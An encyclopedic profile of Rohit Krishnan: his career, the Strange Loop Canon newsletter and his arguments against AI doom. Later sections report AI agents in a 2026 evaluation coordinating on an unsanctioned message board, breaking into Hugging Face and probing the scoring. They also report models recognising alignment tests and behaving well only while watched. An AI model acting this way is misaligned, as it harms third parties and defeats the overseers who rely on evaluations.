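# Rohit Krishnan: career, Strange Loop Canon and work on AI

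## What did Rohit Krishnan study and do before working on AI?

Rohit Krishnan is a technology executive and former investor who writes Strange Loop Canon, a newsletter on technology, economics and business. People who follow the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) usually come across him through its essays on large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. He also runs experiments on AI agents, which are language models that use tools and take a series of actions on their own to complete a task. He has argued against "AI doom", the view that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. OSV, the company behind the podcast *Infinite Loops*, quotes him calling some of the talk about AI risk "a destruction myth", and his contributor page at the magazine Freethink lists a column titled "The AI vibe shift: From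 doom to realism".

Between 2005 and 2023, before he worked on AI, Krishnan founded two software businesses, one of which became an investment fund, then worked in management consulting and later in venture capital, which means investing in young private companies in return for part ownership. On the about page of Strange Loop Canon, he summarizes most of this, without dates or employers, as "an engineer and an economist, ran a hedge fund, worked in 4 continents". (A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment fund that may bet on falling as well as rising prices.)

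### The profiles and whether they match

Nearly all the dates come from *Rohit Krishnan*, a copy of a career profile on a third-party search site. Several entries in the copy lack the employer's name. The best source for the missing names is Asians in Tech's *Rohit Krishnan*, an investor biography from Krishnan's years at Unbound, a technology investment firm. Krishnan seems to have written it, because one sentence begins "Rohit started my career as an entrepreneur", as if someone had replaced "I" with "Rohit" and missed "my".

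The name Rohit Krishnan is not rare, and the investor biography does not mention the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, but two podcasts connect them. In July 2022, Thriving on Overload's *Rohit Krishnan on looking for surprise, passionate curiosity, dynamic loops* (2022) featured the newsletter's writer, an investment director at Unbound who had been a vice president at the venture firm Eight Roads and a leader of McKinsey's growth-technology practice. The investor biography lists the same employers. In 2026, Alethios's *Rohit Krishnan* introduced the newsletter's writer as chief product officer of the data-software company Bodo, a co-founder of Fab AI and McKinsey's former European lead for growth technology. The career profile includes all three jobs and shares three named investments with the investor biography: Duco, Threat Stack and Hibob. It is very unlikely that these sources describe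 different people.

The agreement is weaker evidence about the jobs themselves, because most of these texts probably rely on Krishnan's own account, either directly or through a podcast host's preparation. A claim that appears in four of them may still have only one source.

### Education

Krishnan's engineering degree is the hardest of his degrees to document. Asians in Tech lists a master's in applied economics from Singapore Management University and an MBA from London Business School, but no earlier degree. Only NFX's *Investing Profile*, an entry in a directory of investors, lists a first degree, a bachelor of engineering specialising in computer software from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

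That entry is full of errors. It lists Krishnan as a founder at Karlshochschule, a German university, and at Atrica, a network-equipment maker that Nokia Siemens Networks bought, and it marks almost every job as current. Its education list is more reliable, since the Singapore master's and the London MBA both match the investor biography. The engineering degree is therefore probably real, though a page from the university or from Krishnan would be much better evidence. The entry also lists an exchange at Berkeley's Haas School of Business during the MBA.

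None of the profiles gives dates for Krishnan's degrees. He seems to have gone to school in India. In Clearer Thinking's *Are you working on the most important problem in your field?* (2023), he recalled the college entrance exams there, "like 20 years ago", and said many people he knew stopped going to school for the last couple of years and went to coaching centres instead. If twenty years is roughly right, his first company, in 2005, came during his first degree or soon after it.

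On the same podcast he described studying "as an economist", with lots of equations and a fair amount of coding, and said that for a long time the subject made little sense to him. It began to make sense when he stopped dividing it into microeconomics, macroeconomics and game theory and pictured a network. In this picture, people and firms are nodes, and an action between two of them, such as a sale, creates an edge along which money and information flow. Inflation depends on how a change in one place spreads through the network. Buyers react to a price, firms reset their prices in response, profits and asset prices move, and the central bank's interest rate affects the whole network at once. How long the rate takes to work depends on how fast information spreads.

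In the description "an engineer and an economist", "economist" refers to Krishnan's training, since the career listings contain no job as an economist. "Engineer" refers to both his training and his work with software companies.

### Two companies and a fund, 2005–2010

The first company was Tsunami, which the investor biography describes as "BitTorrent for enterprise data centres". BitTorrent breaks a large file into pieces, and each computer that receives a piece passes it on to others, so no single server has to send out every copy. This saves time in a data centre, where the same large file may have to reach many machines. The career profile has a matching entry for 2005–2006, which doesn't name the company but lists a product for fast, large-scale file transfer within distributed systems that was "successfully commercialised".

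Both accounts end with an exit, which for a start-up normally means that the founders sold their stake. Neither account mentions a buyer or a price, and an exit after about a year could be anything from a good sale to a small deal for the code.

The phrase "ran a hedge fund" refers to Krishnan's second venture. According to the career profile, it began in 2008 as software that looked for anomalous patterns in prices. The program modelled macroeconomic scenarios and used them to build an investment approach based on selected shares, commodity derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something like oil or wheat) and the main market indices. Krishnan sold it to large financial firms, including "bulge brackets" (the biggest investment banks). After the financial crisis it "morphed into hedge fund". The investor biography more modestly calls it an "algo-investment product" that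 he "ran as a fund".

These accounts are consistent. The newsletter's shorter version leaves out the software, which was the original business. Nothing in the longer versions supports the idea of an established firm with outside clients and a staff, which is probably what a reader would imagine from "ran a hedge fund" alone. They don't include the fund's name, where it was registered, how much money it held or whose money it was.

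The missing size matters for the most striking number in the record. The career profile credits the fund with a 141% return in a year and a half during the credit crisis, enough to turn $100 into $241, or about 80% a year. It adds that the fund beat hedge fund indices "by 140%". If that means percentage points, the indices returned about 1% over the same months, which is at least the right sort of figure for a crisis. (If it means that the return was 140% larger than theirs, the indices would have made nearly 59%, and no broad hedge fund index came close to that.)

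The timing is also a little odd, because the fund came "post financial crisis" but the return came "during credit crisis". Both can be true if the fund started after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 and ran into 2010, when the entry ends. That would leave room for eighteen months.

The 141% return is Krishnan's own unverified figure, and it appears in the third-party copy of the profile but in none of the biographies. No outside page seems to mention the fund or its return, though a company or fund register might hold a filing. The figure is possible, because some traders who bet on falling prices in 2008 or on the recovery in 2009 did extremely well, and a small fund can take positions that would be too risky or too big for a large one. But the fund's size is unknown, and the profile does not show whether this was a return on a few thousand dollars of a founder's savings, a return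 on borrowed money or an audited return for outside investors, which would be very different achievements.

### McKinsey, 2011–2016

Krishnan joined the management consultancy McKinsey in 2011 and spent four years as an engagement manager, running client projects day to day. According to the career profile, his team changed how one business software company paid its sales staff, and sales of upgrades and add-on products rose by 10%. For another company, the team designed a new way of bringing products to market, and the profile reports growth of more than two times in annual contract value, the yearly worth of a customer's contract. Krishnan also built a tool for comparing company performance across sectors. The clients are unnamed, so outsiders can't check these results, and some of the credit must belong to the clients.

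In 2015 and 2016 Krishnan worked in McKinsey's practice for fast-growing technology companies, which advised both the companies and the venture capital and private equity firms that invest in them. His work covered Europe, particularly Britain, Scandinavia and the south. Sources differ on his rank. He "co-led" the European effort according to the investor biography, was the European lead according to the career profile and the 2026 introduction by Alethios, and was leader of the practice, with no mention of Europe, according to Thriving on Overload. The first version is the safest because it seems to be in Krishnan's own words, and people rarely understate their own titles.

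### Eight Roads and Unbound, 2016–2023

After advising investors, Krishnan worked for one, as a vice president at Eight Roads Ventures from 2016 to 2018. For this job, the NFX directory and the career profile give the same dates. Briter's *Eight Roads Ventures* describes the company as a global venture capital firm backed by the fund manager Fidelity, with a presence in Europe, India, China, Japan and the United States. Krishnan looked after young companies selling financial, data, security and analytics software to other businesses.

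Both main profiles list Duco (data software), Threat Stack (cloud security) and Hibob (HR software). The investor biography adds Mention Me, and the career profile adds OTA Insight, Decibel Insight and Appsflyer.

Outside records confirm some of Eight Roads' involvement. Tech.eu's *Duco* lists the firm as one of three investors in a €25 million round at the turn of 2017 and 2018, when Krishnan worked there. Tech.eu also links a $20 million round for OTA Insight, a London maker of hotel software, to Eight Roads. Neither record mentions Krishnan, which is normal because funding announcements tend to name the firm and perhaps one partner. His role in each deal therefore remains unclear. "Some investments include" could mean that he found the company, did the analysis or sat on the board.

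Krishnan then worked at Unbound from 2019 to 2023. EY's *UK judging panel* describes Unbound as the long-term technology investment arm of Bharti Global, which invests for India's Bharti family. Shravin Bharti Mittal founded and runs Unbound, whose 21 investments at the time of the EY biography included Databricks, Snowflake and Asana. Krishnan's investor biography also lists Databricks and Asana as the firm's holdings, but none of the profiles connects him with a particular Unbound deal.

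Krishnan's title at Unbound was almost certainly "director". The investor biography, the career profile and the 2022 podcast all give it as "director" or "investment director". NFX's list of the Unbound team and Startup Intros' *Rohit Krishnan* both have "partner", with a usual investment of $10 million. But NFX's own entry on Krishnan has "director", and Startup Intros still showed him at Unbound in 2026, three years after he left. In venture capital, a partner usually has a say in the final decision and a share of the profits, while a director often has neither.

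The claim that Krishnan has worked on four continents is harder to verify. His investor biography covers Britain, the rest of Europe, the United States and Asia, which are usually counted as three continents.

On Thriving on Overload, Krishnan described a spreadsheet he started as a new venture investor. For each company he recorded 20 measures, including numbers such as the growth rate and judgements such as the quality of the management. He planned to look back after a few years and see which had predicted success. Many that he had thought important turned out not to matter, and some that he had dismissed did. He kept the spreadsheet, but came to think it was useful for training his judgement about which measure to weigh most in a given case, since no fixed rule could determine that.

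Krishnan's doubt about prediction also made him tolerant of strange ideas. On Clearer Thinking he even defended the billions of dollars that investors had put into grocery-delivery start-ups, arguing that the failures left behind trained engineers, product managers and useful free software. He said that "bad crazy ideas sound awfully close to good crazy ideas", so investors should be humble about telling them apart. The host, Spencer Greenberg, replied that some ideas would be pointless even if they worked, and that people can rule these out in advance. Krishnan answered that most ideas are modest and that small improvements add up. That is a fair point about his example, two-day delivery, but a weaker one about a late entrant to fifteen-minute grocery delivery.

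At this stage, AI was one subject among many for Krishnan. In the July 2022 interview, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he gave a list of five trends that will change the future, with AI first, as an example of an article not worth reading. He thought a scientific paper on transformers, the neural-network design behind large language models, could be helpful, though with diminishing returns. The following year he left Unbound and co-founded Fab AI.

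## How did Strange Loop Canon begin, and how did it turn to AI?

Krishnan probably started Strange Loop Canon, his Substack newsletter, in 2020, while he was investing for Unbound. In *The Canon* (2021), an end-of-year review, he called 2021 the newsletter's "first full year", which implies that the first posts came slightly earlier. By the time of the review, he had written more than 80 essays and 260,000 words. AI wasn't among the themes he picked out.

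Krishnan began writing as "a solitary learning exercise". On Strange Loop Canon's about page, he describes the blog as an attempt to create a philosophy he could live by that "quickly got away from me".

The newsletter's name comes from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book on self-reference in mathematics, art and music. Krishnan read it in college, and he told Words That Matter, a newsletter in which guests recommend books, that he still doesn't understand all of it. In a strange loop, as Hofstadter uses the term, each step seems to lead to a higher level, but the series ends where it began. One of his examples is a Bach canon that climbs through key after key until it returns to the first. A canon is a musical form in which several voices take up the same tune, so the newsletter's name may be a pun. On his about page, Krishnan gives only the other meaning of "canon", a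 body of rules or principles that a field accepts.

### Slow companies, patrons and the FDA

Most of the early essays are about why institutions stop producing new ideas. In *Why do big businesses seemingly suck at innovation?*, which is still on his list of favourites, Krishnan blames the need for legibility. The people running a large company want its work in a form they can see and measure, and new ideas rarely come in that form. He recommends more comfort with ambiguity and better ways of handling information, and in a related essay he adds that executives need room to make decisions without constantly justifying them.

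Growth makes the problem worse, because the effort of coordination rises much faster than the number of staff. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a thousand people form 499,500. Companies add rules to cope, the rules reduce people's enthusiasm, and managers then add more rules. Experienced employees also leave, taking knowledge that nobody wrote down.

Around the end of 2021, in The Browser's *Rohit Krishnan on bureaucracy, experimentation and problems of scale*, Krishnan applied these ideas to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By his figures, the agency normally takes three or four years to approve a vaccine but took six to eight months during the Covid pandemic. He thought its critics were too quick to blame incompetence or malice for problems caused by bureaucracy, and that replacing staff wouldn't help because new staff would have to follow the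 same rules. He wanted 50 or 100 small FDAs, so that governments could compare how fast each one worked and how often it made mistakes.

Krishnan grew up in Kerala, in southern India, and remembered officials asking for bribes when he needed a passport to study in Singapore. He called that malice and said Western institutions looked decent by comparison. He also told The Browser that his outlook was "far less downside risk-sensitive than the general public opinion", because anyone who wants more experiments has to accept some bad results.

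Krishnan showed the same tolerance for failure in *On Medici and Thiel*, where he called for far more "genius grants" for talented individuals. The title refers to the banking family that paid for much of Renaissance Florence's art and to Peter Thiel, the investor who pays young people to build things instead of going to college. Krishnan reasons from power laws, distributions in which a few cases account for most of the total. If a handful of people make most of the important discoveries, a patron can be wrong about nearly everyone they fund and still do very well.

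In the Strange Loop Canon essay *Illegible Medicis And Hunting For Outliers*, Krishnan called for many more grants, but conceded that start-ups have money as a standard measure of success while charities and research bodies have nothing comparable. A Nobel Prize ten years later would be a good sign, but by then a patron has already made all the grants. It is therefore hard to tell a wise patron from a wasteful one, and the essay's proposal depends on somebody being able to do so.

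Losses can follow a power law too. A research note for the podcast Infinite Loops presented this to Krishnan as "the 'Jurassic Park' argument", that running more experiments raises the chance of an enormous disaster as well as an enormous success. The worst outcome of a sabbatical or a grant is some wasted money. Krishnan and people who fear AI doom disagree mostly about whether the worst outcome of AI is similarly limited.

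### The turn to AI, 2022–2024

Krishnan was probably arguing about AI doom before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. The research note that contains his "destruction myth" remark also mentions a second appearance on the podcast later that year. A site where readers recommend articles and podcasts, upcarta, dates that episode to December 8, 2022. The note must be older than the episode, and the passage on AI older still.

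AI was a side interest, though. The show notes for Krishnan's first appearance on the podcast, in March 2022, list thirteen topics, including Thiel-style patrons, big companies, universal basic income and the decline of eccentricity (Infinite Loops, 2022). None of them was AI, though it may have come up under "World in 2050". The December episode was about curiosity, as was much of the Clearer Thinking interview of March 2, 2023, whose summary covers innovation, mental models and the value of degrees. AI came up in that interview as an example of a field someone might choose because it sounded important, without being curious about it. Podcasts often come out weeks after recording, so the interview may reflect Krishnan's interests at the start of the year.

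By then he had published *Don't Panic: Against The Butlerian Jihad on AI*, on February 24. A book followed in October. When he returned to the Infinite Loops podcast to discuss the book, in *Rohit Krishnan — Demystifying AI* (2024), almost all the topics were about AI, including regulation, open models, consciousness and whether developers were running out of training data. Bureaucracy was one of the few topics carried over from his 2022 appearance.

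The newsletter turned to AI more slowly than the interviews did. In Strange Loop Canon's *Symposium*, a round-up from about September 2023, Krishnan announced the book and listed four recent essays, none mainly about AI. Their subjects were sabbaticals, prediction, the history of innovation and the big technology companies. Of eight posts he published between June and September 2025, at least four were about AI, and the others included notes on Japan and a long piece on falling birth rates. His list of favourites now starts with three AI essays, followed by nine on other subjects.

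Krishnan doesn't seem to have explained why AI became the newsletter's main subject. A likely reason is that he could test language models himself. He had complained for years that society experiments too little, but he had no way to run an experiment like setting up a second FDA. By 2024 he was training small neural networks at home.

### The argument against panic

The "Butlerian Jihad" in Krishnan's title is the ancient revolt in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels in which humanity destroys its thinking machines and bans new ones. In the essay's opening, shown in upcarta's *Don't Panic* (2023), he complained that the debate makes it hard to sound smart and thoughtful as an optimist, and wrote that "optimism is only provable by doing things". By that reasoning, a ban would remove the only way to find out whether the optimists were right. The technology writer Azeem Azhar called the essay "fantastic".

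The complaint is fair, since optimists about new technology do often sound naive and some turn out to be right. But how they sound has little bearing on how dangerous AI is. People who think doom is likely would add that "doing things" is a good test only if people survive to see the result.

Krishnan's "destruction myth" remark was a separate argument about where the fear comes from. According to the Infinite Loops research note, he thought people were imagining a fatal ending and working backwards instead of looking at the problems in front of them. The note includes the usual reply from people who worry about doom, which is that by the time there is enough evidence of the danger, it may be too late for society to change course.

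*The case against prediction*, one of the essays in the 2023 round-up, comes closest to answering the worry about AI, though he wrote it about decisions in general. He argued that organisations rely too much on forecasts, which delay everything, and should get better at seeing the world as it is and reacting quickly. This is good advice for a company whose mistakes lead only to a bad quarter. It answers the worry about AI only if the early mistakes are small enough to recover from, which the other side doubts.

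He made a related point in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people discuss AI risk, under the name Rohit is a Strange Loop. He compared AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, to ordinary software development. He wrote that programmers already test their products, keep assessing them and fix anomalies, and that "the only weird thing in this characterisation is the terminology". This seems right for most faults in most AI products. But the comparison fails if a system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, because ordinary software testing relies on faults showing up when someone looks for them.

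Krishnan's case in 2023 rested mostly on the approach in his early essays, which was to try things, expect failures and respond fast. This was a reasonable case against banning AI based on a story, but a much weaker reason to think the story was false.

### *Building God*

Krishnan first wrote *Building God* as an essay, which he describes as a deeper look at AI development "and what we can expect". The book version, subtitled *Demystifying AI for Decision Makers*, was due out on Kindle on October 25, 2023. The economist Tyler Cowen pre-ordered it and, before reading it, called it "very likely a good book for policymakers" in a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, also titled *Building God*.

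No publisher's name appears on the audiobook's page at Audible, and a computer-generated voice reads the text. Both suggest that Krishnan published it himself.

Krishnan wrote *Building God* for chief executives, policymakers, bankers and advisers who need to understand AI and decide what to do about it, according to the book's Audible description. The book covers the history of the field, what AI could and couldn't do at the time, and how models such as GPT-4 and Claude produce humanlike text. It also explains neural networks and long short-term memory, an older design that helped computers handle sequences such as sentences.

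On the larger question, the description of *Don't Panic* is milder than the title. It presents Krishnan as an optimist about AI who "seriously weighs existential risks" and wants rigorous evaluation to guide development. This is sales copy, and nearly everyone in the AI debate would agree with it. Still, evaluation is a recurring subject in his work, and his next big essay began as an attempt to design an evaluation.

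### What language models couldn't do in 2024

On April 23, 2024, Krishnan published *What can LLMs never do?* in Strange Loop Canon. He wanted a test of step-by-step reasoning that was easy to write and mark but hard to pass. He asked models to fill small grids, three to five squares wide, with letters that form words across and down. All of them failed, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two of the best models of the time. They also failed at sudoku and at Wordle, the game of guessing a five-letter word from clues about earlier guesses.

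He then turned to cellular automata, which are grids of cells that switch on or off according to fixed rules. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row, and each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Krishnan fine-tuned a GPT model (trained it further on his own examples) to predict the next row. It predicted correctly for several of these rules, but only after he reduced the examples to strings of ones and zeros, with no words. When he moved from rows of 32 cells to rows of 64 or 96, it failed, because it had learned to produce the right answers at one size without learning the underlying rule.

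Conway's Game of Life was harder still. It uses a two-dimensional grid, in which a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The fine-tuned model couldn't learn it even on an eight-by-eight grid. Krishnan also built small transformers, gave them explicit information about rows and columns, and added a kind of memory of the previous step, but they failed too. The work took two weeks instead of the two hours he had expected.

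Krishnan's explanation in *What can LLMs never do?* was "goal drift", in which a language model loses track of what it should be attending to over many steps, and errors pile up. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with one pass through the network for each. It couldn't stop halfway through a grid, notice a mistake and go back. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need "fundamental architectural improvements", and that making existing models bigger wouldn't be enough.

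In the essay, Krishnan quotes a good objection to this conclusion from Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who thought unreliability was holding agents back. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time, but at 99.9% per step it succeeds about 90% of the time. On this account, long tasks fail because of small, ordinary errors, and a modest improvement in each step produces what looks like a sudden new ability without any new architecture.

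Recent news had also shown the risk of predicting what GPT models could never do. The programmer Victor Taelin had just offered $10,000 to anyone who could get a GPT model to solve a puzzle that he said such models would "NEVER" solve. Someone claimed the money within a day.

The limits Krishnan himself had identified lasted only a little longer. In the comments on Strange Loop Canon, a reader pointed to a transformer, published three months after the essay, that ran the Game of Life with a single attention layer. One layer is enough because a cell's next state depends on only nine cells, which the layer can count. The transformer design could therefore handle the task, and Krishnan's small models had failed because of how he set them up or trained them.

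The same reader reported that by early 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 could run the game in an ordinary chat. Krishnan replied that the question had been whether a model could do it without writing a program, because that would reveal something about attention. R1 did not need to write one. It was still a transformer, and it wrote out its reasoning at length before answering, which Krishnan had treated in the essay as a partial fix.

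Models took a little longer to solve Wordle. Another reader tried the game with an unspecified DeepSeek model, which guessed "color" in three tries but failed on "vivid" because it wrongly ruled out a final D and didn't correct the mistake. Krishnan had described that kind of failure well. But models have since become far better at long chains of dependent steps, and his essay is now best read as a record of what was hard for them in the spring of 2024.

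His practical advice has held up better than his forecast. He argued that it didn't matter whether a model could work through the Game of Life unaided, as long as it could write a program that did. He wrote that, in his view, a model that wrote such programs when they were needed would be "close to AGI". This is in some tension with the claim that AGI needs a new architecture. Later in 2024, he wrote in another essay that AI was not hitting a wall.

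Safety researchers also use the phrase "goal drift", with a somewhat different meaning. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, uses it for an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned objective over a long period of work. Krishnan's models lost their place in a calculation, whereas an agent that drifts in the newer sense may calculate correctly but pursue the wrong objective.

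### Readership

Strange Loop Canon had more than 24,000 subscribers in 2026, according to the Words That Matter profile. Substack counts usually include free subscribers, and the profile doesn't separate them from paying ones. Krishnan told the newsletter that he writes "essays that I would want to read", based on new research, his own experiments or something he has noticed about the world.

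## Where else does Krishnan publish, and who follows the X account?

Outside the newsletter, most of Krishnan's published writing on AI is in Freethink, an online magazine about technology and progress. His contributor page lists eight undated columns, the two oldest of which he must have written in 2023 or later. *4 dangers of artificial intelligence* mentions ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody instructed in April 2023 to destroy humanity. *To fear AI is to fear Newton and Einstein* refers to that spring's Senate hearings, open letters and call for airstrikes on data centres.

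The other six make up "The Race to AGI", which Freethink describes as a close look at the global contest to build AI that thinks, learns and adapts like a human. They seem to date from 2025. The oldest is about the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model that January, and the newest mentions GPT-5, which came out in August. The remaining columns cover AI policy, engineers' pay, the economy and the military.

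Krishnan's author page at Big Think, another online magazine, has three articles. Two also appeared in Freethink. The third is about bringing AI into an organisation, and its summary includes the advice to "rewrite your rule book and tinker".

### Four dangers

In *4 dangers of artificial intelligence*, Krishnan sorts worries about AI into technical failures, deliberate misuse, side effects on society and harm from AI systems acting on their own. He also separates what is true now from what might be true in the medium term or much later. He thinks the public debate confuses these time frames by treating chatbots that make things up, which already existed, as the same problem as untrustworthy autonomous machines, which were speculation about the far future.

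His main complaint is that scientists can test how destructive a nuclear weapon is but have no similar test for the claim that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The lack of a test is a reason to doubt that claim, but it is equally a reason to doubt his own description of the later dangers as "fanciful". He concedes in the same column that nobody knows whether AI is months or decades from sentience.

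He is more concrete about nearer dangers. He expects companies to keep unreliable AI away from important work, because a bank's security chief offered a new malware detector will ask "How do you know?" and won't buy it without a good answer. He also expects defenders to use AI to find and patch security holes before attackers exploit them. He had tried agents like ChaosGPT himself and found them too brittle to carry out a long plan.

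Krishnan was right about the agents of 2023, but by July 2026 agents could do much more. That month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. AI systems acting on their own had caused harm, though this was nowhere near an attempt at extinction.

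It also resembles the one future risk that Krishnan thought worth dwelling on. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped make American share prices plunge and recover within minutes, and he feared that large numbers of AI systems might interact just as badly. He took some comfort from AI systems being smarter than those trading programs, but at Hugging Face, greater ability made the agents more dangerous.

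The record on cybersecurity is mixed. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes Anthropic's executives as alarmed by how well their model, Mythos, could defeat security systems. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Such a pause can give defenders time, as Krishnan hoped, but developers must choose to hold models back, and his argument gives no reason to expect that all of them will.

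### The vibe shift

By late 2025 Krishnan thought he was winning the argument. In *The AI vibe shift*, he reported "a collective waking up amongst the AI doomers". He attributed this to disappointment with GPT-5 (which he thought was amazing), a year of new models without visible disasters, and complaints from companies that AI was changing too little.

He had called the belief in doom a modern eschatology, meaning a secular version of religious stories about the end of the world. His case against it has three parts:

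- People have always adjusted to technology, and they do so at human speed.
- Organisations have no ready-made gaps for AI to fill, so they must rearrange their work before it is much use.
- Energy, materials, money and coordination limit how fast anything can grow.

He also argues from engineering that developers have to make a technology safe as they build it, because people would refuse to use it otherwise. His example is a car, which nobody would drive if it sometimes blew up or turned the wrong way.

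In 1970, cars were selling well even though more than 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. The federal government had only recently made seat belts compulsory in new cars, after decades in which most buyers did without them. Customers punish faults that they notice and that hurt them, but they are much worse at punishing faults that are rare or that mostly hurt other people. An AI catastrophe would be rare and would mostly hurt other people. The physicist Michael Nielsen treats this as an open problem in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He asks how a civilisation can enjoy the benefits of science while "supplying safety sufficient" to flourish, which implies that enough safety may not arrive by itself.

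Engineers also need to understand a fault before they can fix it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that it is "inherently very scary" that nobody can fully explain or predict what happens inside advanced AI systems. His argument doesn't depend on the systems being conscious. His example is situational awareness, a system's grasp of its own circumstances, which he treats as a symptom of something very complicated going on inside. This matters for testing, because a system that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

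Some people who worried about AI did relax. In *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, a September 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, Nathan Young wrote that his estimate of the chance of doom had fallen from 5% to about 1%. He spent only half an hour writing the post, and still called AI "probably a very serious issue". *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, also says the public had moved on, but that Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had not.

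The lull seems to have lasted less than a year. In April 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson used Krishnan's phrase for the opposite move. In *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived* (2026), he saw the leading labs going from an emphasis on speed to "paranoid caution", and the industry from too few customers to too little computing power. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans told the pollster Quinnipiac that September that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

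AI has also improved faster than Krishnan expected. In *Governing AGI*, another 2025 column, he wrote that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Companies may still adopt AI slowly, as he predicted, but people have less time to adjust to each new ability. Krishnan himself seems undecided about the pace of change, since Freethink's summary of his column on the AGI economy predicts a big, fast and disruptive impact.

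As historical evidence, Krishnan cites John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the atomic bomb and warned in a 1955 essay that the world was becoming dangerously small for its weapons. Krishnan points out that seventy years later, the population has tripled, people are much richer and deaths from wars between states and other armed forces have fallen. He concludes that advanced technology doesn't inevitably lead to catastrophe, "as von Neumann predicted it would".

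Von Neumann didn't predict that. His essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, ends with the hope that humanity will survive, as it had survived earlier tests, and asks for "patience, flexibility, intelligence". This is close to Krishnan's position. Seventy years of survival is also weaker evidence than it looks, because those years include the Cuban missile crisis and other close calls, and a world can survive a serious risk for decades by luck.

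### DeepSeek, chips and rules for AI models

Krishnan is suspicious about who wants regulation. In 2023 he called it "the perfect moat" for established AI companies, which can afford to comply when smaller rivals can't. In *4 dangers of artificial intelligence*, he approves of the trading limits regulators introduced after the flash crash, because by then they knew how the market had failed, but he objects to rules for failures nobody has seen.

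In *Governing AGI*, he argues that the American government's early attempts to control AI models failed because they lacked agreed technical thresholds and a strong body to enforce them. His examples are the White House's AI Bill of Rights, President Biden's 2023 executive order and a risk framework from the standards agency NIST. The AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework are poor examples because they were voluntary, so there was nothing to enforce. The executive order did have a threshold, but President Trump revoked it for political reasons in January 2025, after little more than a year, before anyone had much chance to see whether it worked.

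In *The AI vibe shift*, Krishnan mistakenly writes that some governments "set limits" on the computing power that developers could use. The American order only required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but doesn't ban them.

He also writes that models beyond 10²⁶ already included open ones that anyone could download. This was almost certainly wrong in 2025. A common estimate of training compute multiplies six operations by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) in use at each step and by the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

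6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a thirtieth of the American threshold. It is also below 10²⁵, although Krishnan later lists DeepSeek among the companies whose models had passed that lower mark. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a much more expensive open model, needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵. His mistake about DeepSeek slightly strengthens his broader point, since a fixed compute threshold would have missed one of the most important models of 2025.

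The series' first column, *How DeepSeek rewrote the rules of the AI race*, is also about DeepSeek. Its argument, in Freethink's summary, is that the company proved world-class AI doesn't require vast capital or cutting-edge chips. Investors briefly seemed to agree. Cain (2025) reported in *DeepSeek Is a Wake-Up Call. Is America Listening?* that the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17% of its share price and nearly $600 billion in value on the Monday after R1's release.

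"Proved" is too strong. DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million covered only the final training run of V3, not earlier research and experiments, according to the company's technical report. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had adapted from its then-best chip to comply with American export rules, so they were hardly primitive. Prospect also reported that Anthropic's chief executive claimed DeepSeek had relied on smuggled chips, which DeepSeek denied. The magazine still credited the company with building a novel system around its constraints, and that more modest version of Krishnan's argument is sound.

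Krishnan thinks export controls on chips have worked better than rules for models, but only partly. He cites an estimate that Huawei's chips were about four years behind Nvidia's, and another, from the Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee, that Chinese models were only three months behind American ones. He also expects the advantage in chips to matter less as more chips are used to run finished models, which older chips can often do. In 2025 he referred to "persistent rumors" of chip smuggling. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

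People who want more regulation can accept much of this history and draw the opposite conclusion. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that because technology tends to move faster than law, which they call the "pacing problem", governments should work urgently now to keep their options open. If passing a law takes years and AI changes in months, a government that waits for a clear failure may have no experts, information or legal powers when it comes. Krishnan's complaints about measurement don't apply to preparation that needs no threshold, such as the select committee on AGI that the AI Futures Project recommends in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*.

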